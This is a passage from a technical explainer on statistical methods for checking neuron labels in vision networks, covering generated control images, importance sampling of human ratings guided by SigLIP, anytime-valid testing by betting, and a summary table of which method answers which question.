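The bootstrap frequencies are still useful for measuring how much a label depends on the particular images. If the photographs came in bursts, we should resample whole bursts. For a set with a guarantee, we can use the margins directly and keep every class whose score is within $2r$ of the highest. With 95% confidence, this set includes the class with the highest true score. The set will often be very long because a small dataset can rule out few classes.

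### Retrieved and generated images

Every method so far works better with more images of the class. We need about 70 images to estimate a rate of about 24% to within 10 percentage points, and about 280 to estimate it to within 5. If we collect a fixed number of images from each class, we can still recover P(class | active) using Bayes' rule, provided we know how common the class is where we want to apply the result.

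When no collection has enough examples, a researcher can search the web for them, as in the Concept Induction studies, or generate them. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) scores a neuron's label by giving it to a text-to-image model as a prompt. It then compares the neuron's activations on the generated images with its activations on natural control images from many classes, using AUC and the difference in means. This works for any label someone can write down, including ones with no labelled examples.

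However, an estimate from generated snow leopards applies to the pictures that Stable Diffusion XL produces when prompted for a snow leopard, which may show the whole animal in good light more often than real photographs do. A thousand such pictures can give a very narrow interval around a rate that is wrong for real photographs. Pictures from one prompt may also resemble each other, so the interval would be too narrow even for generated pictures.

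Kopf and colleagues checked how much this matters for output neurons, whose correct labels are known. Across 50 ImageNet classes and four networks, the generated images activated the right neuron slightly more than natural images of the same class did, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. For ResNet18, the correct label had an average AUC of 0.98, and random labels averaged 0.47. If the generated style alone activated these neurons, random labels would have scored above 0.5. The check doesn't cover neurons in the middle of a network, which could still respond to the style. Using generated images of *other* labels as the control group would remove most of that risk.

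### Paying for the right labels

Sometimes images are plentiful but labels are expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that having people label 50,000 images for one neuron and one description costs about $600. The paper is a later version of the crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues, and its figures are less optimistic. Raters were wrong about 23% of the time, compared with 13% in the earlier version. Choosing informative images reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, down from 30, and combining ratings with Bayes' rule reduces the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3, down from 5.

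The choice of images uses *importance sampling*. The aim is to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of a class, which is an average over all images of the product $\bar{a}\bar{c}$. Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{c}$ are the activation and the label, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a rare class, a few images that have the class and activate the neuron contribute most of this average. The method therefore shows an image to raters with a probability of

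$$q(x) = 0.8\, q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\, p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the same for every image and $q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x)$ is proportional to $|\bar{a}\bar{c}|$, with a guess from the SigLIP model in place of the unknown label. Each result then gets a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$, so an image that was 20 times as likely to be shown counts for a twentieth as much. The uniform part ensures that no weight exceeds 5, which protects the estimate from an image that SigLIP wrongly considered irrelevant.

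Importance sampling helps more when SigLIP recognises the class well. With 180 images per neuron, it reduced the average relative error of the correlation from 68% to 9% for classes that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For classes that SigLIP could barely recognise, the error stayed at about 27%.

With a rater error rate of 23%, the combined ratings also depend heavily on SigLIP. If three people say that an image shows class A, the probability that they are right is 4% with a fixed prior of 0.1%, but 97% with a SigLIP prior of 50%.

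With both techniques, the final study covered 1,000 neuron-description pairs and cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. Each pair had 180 images, with three raters per image. Linear Explanations, a method that fits a neuron's whole range of activation, performed best, but the highest correlations were only about 0.2.

The comparison is partly circular, because Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its labels and the study uses SigLIP to interpret the ratings. When a fixed prior replaced SigLIP's guesses, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks. On the vision transformer, though, its average correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, barely ahead of CLIP-Dissect at 0.09.

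### Stopping when there is enough evidence

If each image costs money, it makes sense to check the results along the way and stop early. Ordinary p-values aren't valid when the results decide when to stop. Someone who runs a new test after every image and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will reject a true null hypothesis far more than 5% of the time.

*Testing by betting* solves this problem. *Game Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime Valid Inference* describes the evidence as the return on a bet that would break even on average if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the neuron is active on 5% of a class, and we decide in advance to bet on a rate of 20%. We start with a wealth of 1 and update it after each new image:

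$$\text{wealth} \times \begin{cases} 0.20/0.05 = 4 & \text{if the image activates the neuron} \\ 0.80/0.95 \approx 0.84 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 1, so we don't expect to gain, and the chance that our wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. We can therefore check our wealth after every image and reject at the 0.05 level as soon as it reaches 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas explain in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* that the researcher can use the data so far to decide whether to stop or collect more without losing control of the false-positive rate.

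Class B's two active images out of five would bring the wealth to 9.6, which is below the 20 needed to reject. If a sixth image activated the neuron, the wealth would be 38 and we could stop. But if we picked class B because of its first five images, we have to start again from a wealth of 1 with new images. Class A's 12 active images out of 50 would give a final wealth of about 24,000. This is enough to reject even after correcting for 1,000 classes, which raises the target from 20 to 20,000.

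Being able to stop early weakens the evidence. Class A's exact p-value of 5 in a million corresponds, by the same measure, to a wealth of about 200,000, which is more than the bet earns from the same 50 images. A badly chosen bet can also fail. If the neuron's true rate is 24%, the test needs between 15 and 22 images on average. If the true rate is 10%, betting on 20% loses money in the long run, even though the neuron responds at twice the base rate. Better strategies adjust the bet using the results from earlier images.

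Stopping early also inflates the estimate. If the first three images all activate the neuron, the wealth is 64 and the test ends with an observed rate of 100%. The rejection is valid, but we need new images to estimate the rate.

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) uses betting to test whether a "concept" matters for a model's predictions, while controlling the false positive and false discovery rates. Its null hypothesis is a form of conditional independence, so its tests don't estimate how often a unit is active on a class. For that purpose, sequential tests are most useful when someone has to generate or label each image, because they can stop early. There is little reason to stop early with 50,000 labelled images already on disk.

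### Choosing a method by question and class count

The figures in this table are for the invented neuron, with a base rate of 5%. (Whether training produced a response is a separate question, which calls for a comparison with random networks.)

| Question | Method | Images of the class needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which true rates fit the data for one class? | Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval | About 70 for a margin of 10 points at a rate of 24% |
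| What is the best guess for each of many classes? | Shrinkage | Any number, but the prior decides the answer for very small classes |
| How wrong could the estimate be for any of 1,000 classes? | Margins of Yan and colleagues | At least 6 to learn anything, about 2,100 for a margin of 5 points |
| Would the label change if we resampled the images? | Bootstrap | No fixed number, but a class with no active images can never win |
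| How well does a description fit the neuron across the dataset? | Importance sampling with human raters | Few, if a model such as SigLIP can find them |
| Is the rate above the base rate, when each image is expensive? | Betting | At least 3, and 15 to 22 on average if the true rate is 24% |
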